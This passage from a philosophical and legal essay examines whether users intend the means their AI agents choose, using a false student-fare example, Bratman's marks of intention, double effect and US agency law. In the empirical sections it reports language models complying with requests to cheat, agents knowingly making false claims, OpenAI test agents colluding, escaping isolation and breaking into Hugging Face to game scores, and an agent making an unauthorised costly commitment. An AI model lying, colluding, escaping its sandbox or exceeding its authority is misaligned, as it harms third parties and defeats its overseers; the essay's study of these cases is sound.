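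Chai and Railton approach the question by describing agency as a profile of capacities that come in degrees. These capacities are representing the world, having goals, assigning expected values to options, deciding, planning and monitoring oneself, learning, and doing all this without outside control. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room has them to a low degree, and an AI agent that books flights has them to a higher degree. But they say that chatbots have no unified self, consciousness or emotions, and only simulate traits such as supportiveness.

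They don't think this prevents AI agents from following or breaking norms, because corporations do both without having a single mind. The comparison supports the proxy model more than the partner model. A corporation can make a contract or break a promise, but it does so through people who have intentions. An AI agent that lacks intentions has no such people to supply them.

The user can intend that the agent book her a seat whether or not the agent intends anything, just as the traveller to Venice could intend that a tethered donkey wake him. But the agent's intentions affect whether anyone lied to the airline, because a lie, as traditionally defined, requires an intention to deceive. If the user knew nothing about the student fare and the agent has no intentions, nobody lied to the airline, although it received a false statement that perhaps counts as the user's.

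## Means the user foresees, suspects or never imagined

If the user in Berlin can intend what her agent does, she can intend its false declaration. Earlier we compared a user who chose the agent because it falsely claims student fares with one who had never thought about fares. Most people who delegate are probably somewhere between these two. They may know that the agent cuts corners and not care, or suspect it and not ask.

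### Bratman's three marks of an intention

Kamm tests for intention with three marks from Bratman's theory. Someone who intends something works out the further means to it, pursues it and rules out plans that conflict with it. Suppose a user knows her agent will falsely declare her a student, because it has claimed a student fare on each of her last four trips. She uses it because it is the only agent her employer provides, and she would be just as happy with an honest ticket. She doesn't wonder which airlines ask for a student card. If the airline rejects the declaration, she won't pursue it further and will let the agent book B. The declaration also doesn't rule out any of her other plans. She could write to the airline that evening and offer to pay the difference, which would make no sense if she intended the airline to go on treating her as a student. Liao reports that Kamm makes a similar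 point about the looping trolley track, where someone who turns the trolley can consistently go on to try to push the bystander out of its way. By all three marks, this user foresees the declaration but doesn't intend it.

Liao thinks the first two marks are too strict. Suppose your mortal enemy asks you to pass a tray at a party, and you notice that it holds nuts, which he doesn't know and to which he is deathly allergic. You pass the tray. You weren't looking for a way to kill him, and you won't try anything else if he decides not to eat any, but you clearly intend his death. Similarly, a user could happen to be watching when the agent asks for approval to declare her a student, think "that will save me 30 euros", and click. She hadn't been looking for a student fare and wouldn't try again if the airline refused, but she intends the declaration. So someone who shows the first two marks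 probably has the intention, but someone who lacks them may have it too. Liao's examples don't count against the third mark, which seems the most useful of the three here. The user who clicks to save 30 euros can't coherently also plan to pay them back.

Kamm rejects a simpler test, which is whether the user would still have used the agent if it weren't going to lie. In her example, we throw a party to have fun, and we wouldn't throw it if we had to clean up alone. We go ahead because we expect our guests to feel indebted and help, but we don't throw the party *in order to* make them feel indebted. A user who would go to Lisbon only for under 130 euros, and who knows that the agent will get that price by lying, could likewise say that she is going because the lie will make the trip affordable, not in order to have the airline lied to. Liao doubts that this distinction matters much morally.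 He imagines inviting a rich friend to an expensive restaurant because the friend is sure to insist on paying. Even if we don't invite him in order to make him pay, we seem to be taking advantage of him, and the user seems to be taking advantage of the airline.

### Suspecting, and having no idea

A person can intend something she thinks very unlikely, so a user who only suspects that the agent will lie might still intend the lie. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describes two people who each ask a rich uncle to run out into the rain and roll up the car windows. Each knows there is a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike the uncle. The first ignores the risk as negligible. The second will inherit the uncle's fortune and sends him out hoping he will be struck. Only the second intends the uncle's death, though the probability is the same in both cases.

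Suppose two users have read complaints about the agent, and each thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it will claim a student fare. One prefers it to a more scrupulous agent because of that chance. She intends the claim, as Bratman's video-game player intends to hit a target he will probably miss. The other chose the agent for its speed and regards the chance as a drawback, so she is taking a risk but doesn't intend the claim. How strongly a user suspects that the agent will do something therefore doesn't determine whether she intends it.

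A user who doesn't know that student fares exist shows none of the three marks. She might have approved if the agent had asked her, but that is evidence of her character, not of what she intended on Wednesday. McMahan makes the related point that a pilot who intends to bomb the civilians in a city does not intend to bomb his cousins if he is unaware that they are among them.

### The terror bomber and the tactical bomber

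Philosophers usually illustrate the difference between intending and foreseeing with two pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to demoralize the enemy. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will also kill civilians nearby. Both may be equally certain of causing the same number of deaths, but only the terror bomber intends them. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, holds that it can be permissible to cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong.

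The user who knows about the declaration is not quite like either pilot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* sets out a version by Joseph Mangan (1949) with four conditions:

- The action is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not what produces the good effect.
- There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

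Civilian deaths don't help the tactical bomber destroy his target, so he meets the third condition. The user meets the second, since she is not settled on the lie, but she fails the third, because the lie gets her a seat on C. She also seems to fail the fourth, since saving 30 euros is not a serious reason. Philosophers devised the doctrine for killings, and it may not apply well to cheating an airline. Still, the lie resembles the death that frees a hospital bed, because she knows the lie serves her end but doesn't intend the lie.

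### How closely an effect is tied to a means

Jonathan Bennett points out that the terror bomber only needs the civilians to *appear* dead until the enemy surrenders. If they hid in deep shelters and everyone believed they had died, his plan would still work. So perhaps he intends only that they seem dead. The user who picks the agent for its false student fares could argue similarly. She needs the airline's computer to charge her 120 euros, but she doesn't need anyone to believe anything false. If people intend as means only what their ends strictly require, she doesn't intend to deceive anybody.

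Philippa Foot answers that killing the civilians is so close to making them appear dead that we must treat the killing as intended too. But it is hard to say how close is close enough. McMahan describes someone whose only defence against a murderous attacker is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas think she can intend only to stop him while knowing that the flames will kill him, and McMahan finds this plausible. But burning a man to death is about as close to stopping him as killing civilians is to making them appear dead. So if closeness means that the bomber intends to kill, it seems to mean that she does too.

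Warren Quinn suggested that we stop asking whether the harm itself was intended. He thought it especially hard to justify deliberately involving people in something that harms them in order to further your purpose through their involvement. This covers the terror bomber, who needs the explosions to hit the civilians. McMahan replies that it also covers the first nephew, who deliberately involves his uncle in closing the car windows, which leads to the uncle's death. It even covers an official who summons someone to jury duty, which harms her by restricting her freedom. Quinn tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the action violate a right. But sending an uncle out to close the windows doesn't violate his rights, so Quinn's amended view also excuses the nephew who hopes for lightning.

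On McMahan's own proposal, intending an effect on someone counts morally like intending harm if the person intending it believes that the effect is also a harm under another description, or that it is enough in the circumstances to cause a significant harm or make one highly probable. This gives a sensible answer about the user who wants the student fare. She may strictly intend only that the airline charge her 120 euros, but she knows that this also means the airline loses money she owes it. The proposal doesn't cover the user who has no idea, and it probably doesn't cover one who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution to the problem of closeness has emerged.

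Our judgements about what someone intended may also be unreliable. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. In the encyclopedia's example, someone steers a runaway trolley onto a track worker. If she does it to spare a rare wildflower, we are inclined to say that she intended his death, but if she does it to save five people, we tend to call his death a side effect. Similarly, we might say that the user "meant" the agent to lie about being a student, but not that she meant it to enter a made-up fax number on a form that required one, though she may have had the same attitude to both.

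### Keeping one's hands clean

If people intend only what they are settled on, a user can avoid intending anything shady by giving the agent a goal and asking no questions, which may seem too easy. McMahan raises the same worry about limiting intended means to what is strictly necessary, since people could then narrow their intentions until the doctrine of double effect ruled out almost nothing.

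But a person can be to blame for a result she didn't intend. The encyclopedia lists the opposite assumption as a common misreading of the doctrine. A doctor who treated the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine couldn't defend himself by saying that he had only foreseen the death. Michael Walzer (1977) argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must be willing to take on extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce it. For the user who knows about the declaration, this could mean paying 30 euros more for B. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) summarizes a psychological model by Bertram Malle and colleagues that likewise connects blame for unintended outcomes with whether someone should and could have prevented them. The user could have tried to prevent the outcome by adding one sentence to her instruction.

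Some users also choose not to know what their agent does. Suppose a user suspects that her agent lies about fares. She considers telling it to state nothing false, but decides against it because she might have to pay more. She also turns off the part of the confirmation that shows the type of fare. By Bratman's marks of intention, she intends to remain ignorant, since she looks for ways to avoid finding out, would try another if the first failed, and has ruled out booking through her employer's travel office, where she would have found out. It doesn't follow that she intends the lie, since she may hope that the agent is honest. But she can't use her ignorance as an excuse, because she stayed ignorant in order to have that excuse.

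A user who had no reason to suspect anything is in a different position. Whether she should still have wondered how the agent gets its prices depends on how much harm the agent might do, how likely that harm was, and how easily she could have checked. For a flight to Lisbon, reading the confirmation seems about as much as anyone could ask of her.

### Die rolls reported by a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people behave less honestly when they can leave the means to a machine (*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, *Nature*, 2025). Participants in the United States saw ten die rolls on a screen and received one cent for each point they reported. The rolls totalled 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents, and reporting a six every time earned 60. In the first study, which had 597 participants, some reported the rolls themselves and the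 rest had to delegate the reporting to a simple program. In the second study, which had 801, those offered a program could choose whether to use it, and about half did.

| Condition | What the participant did | Participants, first and second study | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 152 and 205 | About 95% |
| Rules | Told the program what to report for each number from one to six | 142 and 104 | About 75% |
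| Training data | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples for the program to learn from | 150 and 103 | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 153 and 99 | About 15% |

(For the second study, the three delegation rows count only participants who chose to delegate.)

We shouldn't conclude from the last figure that 85 per cent of people wanted the machine to cheat as much as it could. The dial had seven positions, and participants counted as honest only if they chose the one at the accuracy end. Somebody who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. Köbis and colleagues also analysed the reported rolls as numbers, and their main findings held, so the way they sorted participants can't fully explain them.

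Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. A dial lets people bring about false reports without having to specify any. This explanation fits the results well, but participants with different states of mind could have turned the dial to the same position. One may have been settled on false reports and glad not to spell them out. Another may have wanted the money and given no thought to where it would come from. A third may have realized that the program might cheat and preferred not to think about it.

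The task also differs from the Lisbon case because there was no honest way to earn more than 35 cents. Anyone who understood the task and turned the dial towards profit knew that the extra money could come only from false reports, and would find it hard to claim that she merely foresaw them. But some participants may not have worked this out, and we can't tell from a single setting who did. A stricter test would show participants that their program had reported honestly and let them move the dial again. Those who then moved it further towards profit would show Bratman's second mark.

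In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a chatbot. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no good evidence that they asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from the human. Independent readers thought 40 per cent did. To measure what the writers intended, the researchers also asked what they *expected* the agent to report for each roll. This question measures foresight, because a writer who expected the chatbot to inflate her rolls but wished it wouldn't would have given the same answer as one who wanted it to.

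The clearest evidence about intention may come from a supplementary study in which people chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. These participants resemble the user who picks her agent because it falsely claims student fares.

Human agents complied with about 25 to 40 per cent of requests to cheat fully, across the die-roll task and a similar one about declaring income for tax. Four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied with about 95 per cent of these requests in the die-roll task and about 60 per cent in the tax task. Newer models may behave differently. Cheating fell most when the user's instruction ended with a sentence that flatly forbade misreporting. General reminders about honesty had less effect.

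*Trilemma* (2026) is less encouraging about such instructions. To claim a task they wanted, its agents had to say something false or misleading, reveal a confidential reason, or refuse to explain. Among 100 agents built on five recent models, 28 made false claims after an instruction to be honest, compared with 30 without one. A user who tells her agent to state nothing false has taken a sensible precaution, but she can't assume it has worked. In the main experiment, 20 agents acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false and made it anyway. Of these, 18 first argued their doubts away, and 12 of the 18 ended up treating the claim as true.

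### How people judge a user who set only the goal

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States about an invented case in which a user asks an AI system to make money and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. Between 52 and 56 people read each of three versions and rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100.

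| Version | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | How far the user could foresee the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user sets the goal and tells the AI to hack accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 | 81.0 |
| The user sets the goal and the AI chooses the means | 49.7 | 73.7 | 42.3 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the means | 49.4 | 73.2 | 41.3 |

Readers blamed the user 37 points less when she left the means to the AI, but they still blamed her a good deal. They blamed her just as much when the AI had thought of making money by itself, so setting the goal seems to have added nothing to her blame, perhaps because asking for money is innocent and readers were blaming her for using such a system at all. In a further experiment, mentioning the system's developer made people see the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause of the harm.

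The study doesn't show how readers would judge a user who suspected that the AI might break the law. Ratings of foresight and blame moved in the same direction, so readers would probably blame her more than a user who had no idea. Asking readers about a user who had read complaints, or who had turned off the notifications, would test this directly.

Other experiments address related questions. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites one in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines, but expected developers to pay more. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) studied people who took advice and then acted for themselves. Participants punished selfish choices less when those choices followed selfish advice, and it made no difference whether the advice came from an AI or a human. A user who delegates may expect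 similar leniency, but her case differs because the agent takes the final action.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which a model must use a known weakness in a particular program to retrieve a piece of text called a flag. According to abstatisticalconsulting, in *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, the test's standard prompt asks only for an exploit of that weakness, though OpenAI may have changed the wording.

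METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, so they could pass only by cheating. An agent in that position can also abandon its end, but OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its agents rarely did. Some noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company went beyond their task but carried on, while others refused to take part.

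By Bratman's marks of intention, OpenAI did not intend the break-in. It had not looked for ways into Hugging Face, the attack conflicted with its plan to keep the agents isolated, and it began stopping the test runs after an alert on 19 July exposed the activity. The break-in also didn't serve OpenAI's end, which was to find out what its models could do. The agents were pursuing a high score, but a score obtained by cheating doesn't measure that. Flight C, by contrast, did get the user to Lisbon.

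It is harder to say what OpenAI foresaw. It reports that it had tested the barriers around the agents, and that the agents got through by using previously unknown weaknesses. But as early as late May, one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI says the people who handled a related problem on 5 July didn't grasp what the earlier team had seen. So the evidence was spread across the company, and perhaps no one suspected an attack on an outsider.

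OpenAI had also taken a risk by running these tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure what the models could do. It ran them without the monitoring of the models' reasoning that it used elsewhere, and now estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In later tests, the instructions and software around its public chatbot made such behaviour over 100 times less likely. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs, and a company can be responsible for that failure without having intended or predicted what followed.

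The evidence about the agents is better than the evidence about OpenAI's beliefs. METR's three investigators spent six days at the company and had about 1,300 transcripts, although the AI tools they relied on to read them often made mistakes. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or check its report, so the account of what the company knew comes largely from the company.

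### Reviews that users did not write

Ordinary users are much less able to test the systems they use, but they may know more about the task. Köbis and colleagues mention Rytr, a company whose AI service wrote customer reviews. A user gave it vague guidance, and it produced a review full of specific false claims. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission approved an order against the company for giving subscribers the means to generate deceptive reviews. The service was simpler than an AI agent, since it only wrote the text.

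The goal was a persuasive review, and the harmful step was inventing the details. Users would have differed in what they believed about those details. A user who had bought a kettle, asked for a review of it and read the result could see at once that the story about taking it camping in Norway was false. If she posted the review anyway, she intended to publish a claim she knew was false, even though the software had generated it. If she posted it unread, she might have intended only to publish a good review. But she was the one person who could easily have checked it, and if she left it unread because she suspected what was in it, her ignorance was deliberate.

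## How the law extends authority from a goal to the steps toward it

None of the philosophical principles so far makes a step the user's own just because somebody took it to achieve her goal, but the law of agency comes closer to doing so. When one person acts for another, authority to pursue a goal can extend to steps that the person who set the goal never mentioned, and she may then have to pay for them.

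In the United States, this law comes mostly from court decisions, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes in its Restatement (Third) of Agency. Cheong and colleagues note that courts and legislatures widely treat the Restatement as authoritative. The Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two people in which one, the principal, shows that she wants the other, the agent, to act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees. A court in Berlin might apply different rules to the user there, but we can ask how the American rules would treat her. Since an agent in this sense is a person, suppose first that the user gives the Lisbon task to a human assistant.

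### What the assistant may do

Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024), a teaching text, prints section 2.02 of the Restatement, which sets the limits of an agent's actual authority. It covers two kinds of step:

- steps that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply
- steps "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives"

Both depend on what the assistant reasonably understands the user to have said and to want when he decides how to act. If he knows what she means by her words, he may act on that meaning. Otherwise, he may act on the meaning a reasonable person in his position would give them, considering the context and his duty to serve her interests.

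In the casebook's example, someone told to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a gaming system. In a harder exercise, a woman's relatives have authorized her to settle a lawsuit with a man who cuts timber on the family's land, and the question is whether she may give him the land. That might well end the lawsuit, but it is hard to believe the family wanted to end it that way. So a step can achieve the principal's goal and still be outside the agent's authority.

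In another exercise, a photographer has authorized his business manager to deposit cheques, and she believes that she may not make other agreements for him. A magazine sends a cheque with a condition on the back that anyone who endorses it gives up all claims against the magazine. If she signs, she seems to have authority to deposit the cheque but not to give up his claims, although one signature does both. Intention is similar, since an action can be intentional under one description but not another.

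### Authority compared with means-end coherence

The test of actual authority differs from Broome's requirement on nearly every point.

| | Broome's requirement | Actual authority |
|---|---|---|
| Whose beliefs count | Those of the person with the end | Those of the person acting for her |
| Whether the beliefs must be reasonable | No | Yes |
| Whether the means must be necessary | She must believe that it is | No, it can be incidental |
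| Whether she must have the means in mind | Yes | No |
| Whether the means must be up to her | She must believe that it is | No |
| What follows | She is incoherent if she keeps the end and these beliefs without intending the means | The other person may take the step, and it can bind her |
| When it stops applying | As soon as she gives up the end or one of the beliefs | When the other person has notice that she has withdrawn the authority, or should realize that she no longer wants the step |

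The loyalty scheme shows why it matters whose beliefs count. The user has never heard of the scheme, so she isn't incoherent if she doesn't intend to join it. But if her assistant discovers that the airline sells seats only to members, and that joining is free, he can reasonably enrol her. His authority to get her to Lisbon covers this step even though she has never thought about it.

As the last row of the table shows, authority can outlast the end it was for. Suppose that at noon, during her meeting, the user decides to stay in Berlin but tells nobody. She no longer intends to be in Lisbon, so the requirement no longer applies to any flight. But under the Restatement, withdrawing authority takes effect only when the assistant has notice of it. If he buys a ticket at five past twelve, she must pay for it even though she no longer intends to go.

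### The seat, flight C and the declaration

The assistant clearly has authority to buy the user a seat. He also has authority to choose between A and B, although neither is necessary, because she asked him to get her there and left the choice of flight to him. If the airline sold C to everyone for 120 euros, he could choose that too.

He is much less likely to have authority to declare her a student. A reasonable assistant would not think she wanted him to lie to an airline to save 30 euros, especially when the airline might cancel her ticket. Even if she told him to lie, he might have no duty to obey, because the American Law Institute text requires agents to follow only *lawful* instructions.

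Under section 2.01, an agent acts with actual authority only if he reasonably believes that the principal wishes him to act that way. If A and B are full, the lie is necessary for reaching Lisbon and may seem to fall under the word "necessary" in section 2.02, but the assistant could hardly be confident, without asking her, that she wishes it to lie.

The assistant's authority to lie can also differ from what the user intends. Suppose she chose this assistant because she had heard that he claims false student fares, but told him only to find her a seat. She intends the false declaration, but he may have no authority to make it, since she has not told him she wants it. Suppose instead that she has thanked him for false student fares on four earlier trips. This time she has decided to travel honestly but forgets to tell him. He could reasonably believe that she wants another student fare, so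 he may have authority to make a declaration she does not intend.

The user can be liable for the lie even if she didn't authorize it. An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of employment. Under the Restatement's test, an act is outside that scope when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Suppose the assistant is the user's employee. He lied while doing the work she gave him, in order to get her a cheap seat, so the airline could have a claim against her for a deception that she neither intended nor authorized. The lie's connection with her goal matters here, but that connection depends on the assistant's intention rather than hers.

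### What the airline believes

A principal can also owe money because of what a third party believes. An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes, based on something the principal said or did, that the agent is authorized. Suppose the user tells the airline that her assistant handles all her travel, but privately tells him to spend no more than 200 euros. If he buys a ticket for 350, the airline can probably make her pay for it, even though he disobeyed her and she did not intend the purchase.

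In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, the law professor DeMott describes two cases that show how much a principal must have done to be bound by a contract someone else makes in its name. In the first, Albert Arillotta used an email address at a company called Recovery Express to order old railway cars from CSX Transportation. He took the cars, and his cheque for about 115,757 dollars bounced. CSX sued Recovery Express, which had given him the address, but lost. The court reasoned that if an email address were enough to show authority, a night watchman could bind a company to the same contracts as its president.

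In the second case, from 1917, Thomas Edison's recording company hired singers to perform live so that audiences could hear how accurate its recordings were. The company had authorized the man who engaged the singers to offer only pay that depended on each recital's revenue, but he promised them unconditional pay. The singers didn't know about the limit, and such conditions were unheard of for recitals, so the court held that they could rely on his promise.

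### Accepting the step afterwards

A principal can also accept an unauthorized act after it has happened, which lawyers call ratification. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* quotes the Restatement's definition, under which affirming another person's earlier act gives it the same effect as if that person had acted with actual authority. The law limits whose acts a principal can ratify. The court applied that limit in the case reported there, in which the recipient of an unlawful advertising text sued five defendants for ratifying it.

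If the user reads her assistant's confirmation, sees that he has declared her a student, and decides to keep the ticket, she has probably ratified the purchase and perhaps the declaration too. If the confirmation shows only a flight number, it is harder to say that she has accepted the declaration, since she doesn't know about it.

Means-end coherence has nothing like ratification, because a decision the user makes at five o'clock can't make it true that she intended the declaration at noon. The law treats the purchase as if she had authorized it earlier to settle what she and the airline owe each other, whether or not that matches her earlier state of mind.

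### When the assistant is a program

These rules do not transfer easily to AI agents, because the Restatement's definition requires the agent to be a person. DeMott, writing shortly before the Restatement was published, says that a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense because it cannot have rights or obligations. Agency law treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine, even if it malfunctions in a way that nobody anticipated.

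This can leave the user worse off than if she had used a human assistant. She could then argue that the assistant had no authority to declare her a student. But if the software is her instrument, there is no separate agent whose authority she can dispute, and the airline has received a false form from her, much as if she had typed it.

A court could still borrow part of section 2.02 by asking how a reasonable person given the user's instruction would have understood it, whether or not the software understands anything. That would sensibly limit what her instruction covered, but it would extend the Restatement's test to something the Restatement does not count as an agent.

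American legislation also treats software as a tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it. DeMott reports that the Act's official commentary calls such an agent a machine and a tool of its user. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Proskauer. Under the Massachusetts version, in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. So the user's software and the airline's website could form a contract for flight C while she sat in her meeting.

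The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted in 2024, binds nobody until a state enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't agreed, the law attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the law, this is the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited. The user doesn't have to know about the system's individual operations, and a court need not determine what she actually had in mind. Her objection that her purpose was to reach Lisbon, not to make a false declaration, therefore wouldn't settle the question.

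Article 7 also says that an unexpected result is not enough, on its own, to prevent attribution. Article 8, which states may leave out, gives the user some protection. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the airline cannot rely on an action by her software if two conditions hold:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The airline knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that she did not expect it.

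Suppose the software gets stuck and buys the same passenger twelve seats on flight B within a minute. She could not reasonably have expected this, and the airline should realize that something has gone wrong, so it could not hold her to all twelve purchases. But the airline would have no reason to suspect a problem with a single ticket at the student fare, even if the declaration would have astonished her. The first condition also depends on what each user could have known, so a user who had read complaints about false student fares would find it harder to say that she could not have expected one.

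### Whose agent the software is

Recent proposals disagree about whether to extend agency law to AI agents. Cheong and colleagues argue against it, partly because the user isn't the only one giving the software instructions. The companies that train the model, run it and build the agent all shape what it does, and the user may not see how. They cite a study of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. If an agent books flight A because the airline pays the agent's maker a commission, it may have chosen the flight to serve the maker's end, even though the flight also serves the user's.

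Their other reasons concern an agent's duties. A human agent must be loyal, keep the principal informed, take care and follow lawful instructions. One who fails to do so can lose money or reputation. Software has neither to lose, and it sometimes ignores lawful instructions and follows unlawful ones.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the argument, shows that it can be hard to tell who is acting for whom. If a customer asks Alaska Airlines' own AI agent to book her a flight for under 300 dollars, she is at best a third party dealing with the airline's representative. If a company uses AI agents to represent novice authors to publishers, the company could be the authors' agent and take full responsibility for what its software does. On this approach, the result in the Lisbon case could depend on who supplied the software. If the airline's own assistant had marked the user as a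 student without asking her, the airline could hardly claim that she had deceived it.

These objections are strongest against giving software an agent's duties. They don't show that a user should be free of the contracts it makes for her. Treating the software as her tool would bind her to those contracts without assuming that it is loyal or that lawsuits can deter it.

### Leaving the means to a contractor

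In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes adapting existing doctrines to decide who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. Someone who hires an independent contractor specifies a result, leaves the methods to the contractor, and is generally not liable if those methods are wrongful. Yao thinks a user who gives an AI agent only a goal is in a similar position. If the agent chooses a harmful means, liability should fall first on the company that built or deployed the agent without adequate limits, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means.

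In one of Yao's cases, reported by the *New York Times* in March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about 31,000 dollars. He said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao argues that a general request for access to the event should not authorize a promise of that size. A human assistant probably would have had no actual authority to make that promise either, just as the woman settling the timber lawsuit seems to have none to give away the land.

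To sort such cases, Yao would have courts ask four questions about the agent's records:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of subgoals or software actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the permissions the agent had?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that affects a third party, without asking for confirmation?

For flight C, the first two answers are yes. The declaration was a means to the user's goal, so it falls under Yao's contractor rule, and the agent's maker might be liable for not making the agent ask her first. When no such chain exists, Yao compares the agent to an employee on a "frolic", a substantial departure from his work for purposes of his own, for which the employer is not liable. DeMott rejects this comparison for programs that malfunction. Her view seems to describe present agency law better, since a program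 is not an employee, but Yao is proposing how courts could adapt the law.

Yao supports the proposal with Bratman's theory of shared activity, inferring that the user's plan must include any high-risk step the agent takes. But Bratman requires only that subplans mesh, and the declaration could mesh with the user's plans without her having approved it. Yao also says that the liability rules do not follow directly from Bratman's theory. A better reason for asking her first is that it could prevent harm.

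The contractor comparison is also more persuasive for wrongs than for contracts. A contractor whom the user has authorized to buy a ticket can bind her to the purchase even if she isn't liable for how he obtained the discount. A court could similarly make her pay for flight C and hold the software's maker liable for the false declaration. AB 316, a California law that Yao discusses, would allow this. It prevents people who developed, modified or used an AI system from using as a defense merely that the system acted autonomously, but it doesn't specify how to divide responsibility among them.

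Lawmakers and courts are still working out the details. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) reports that the European Law Institute adopted model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025. As of May 2026, the Institute had not yet approved the paper's own draft terms for businesses. The court cases that Yao uses concern related problems, not purchases by a user's agent. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court found that lawyers had failed in their duty by filing a brief that cited precedents ChatGPT had invented. A 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* came in a lawsuit over a companion chatbot.

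### Bound by a step she did not intend

The law has reasons to bind people to steps they did not intend. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, argues that agency law lets people act through others but stops them from using this to escape the consequences of their choices. This would explain why the user may have to pay for flight C. She benefits from having someone or something else book her travel, and the airline needs to know whom to charge. Both reasons apply whether or not she had settled on that flight.

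So a court's decision that she must pay is no evidence that she intended the booking, or that rationality required her to intend it. A decision that she owes nothing would be equally poor evidence that she did not intend it, because she might have secretly hoped for the declaration.

Some legal questions do depend on what the user intended or knew. The UNCITRAL guide separates attributing an action to someone from deciding what liability follows, and notes that contract law sometimes requires an intention or knowledge of the circumstances. The Model Law's drafters considered a rule for finding a user's state of mind from how the system was designed and the circumstances in which she put it into operation, but decided to leave the matter to judges. Suppose the airline accuses two users of deliberately deceiving it. One chose her software because it lies about student fares, and the other had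 never thought about fares. Both may owe the airline the same money, but a judge deciding whether they meant to deceive it will need evidence of what each wanted, knew and planned.
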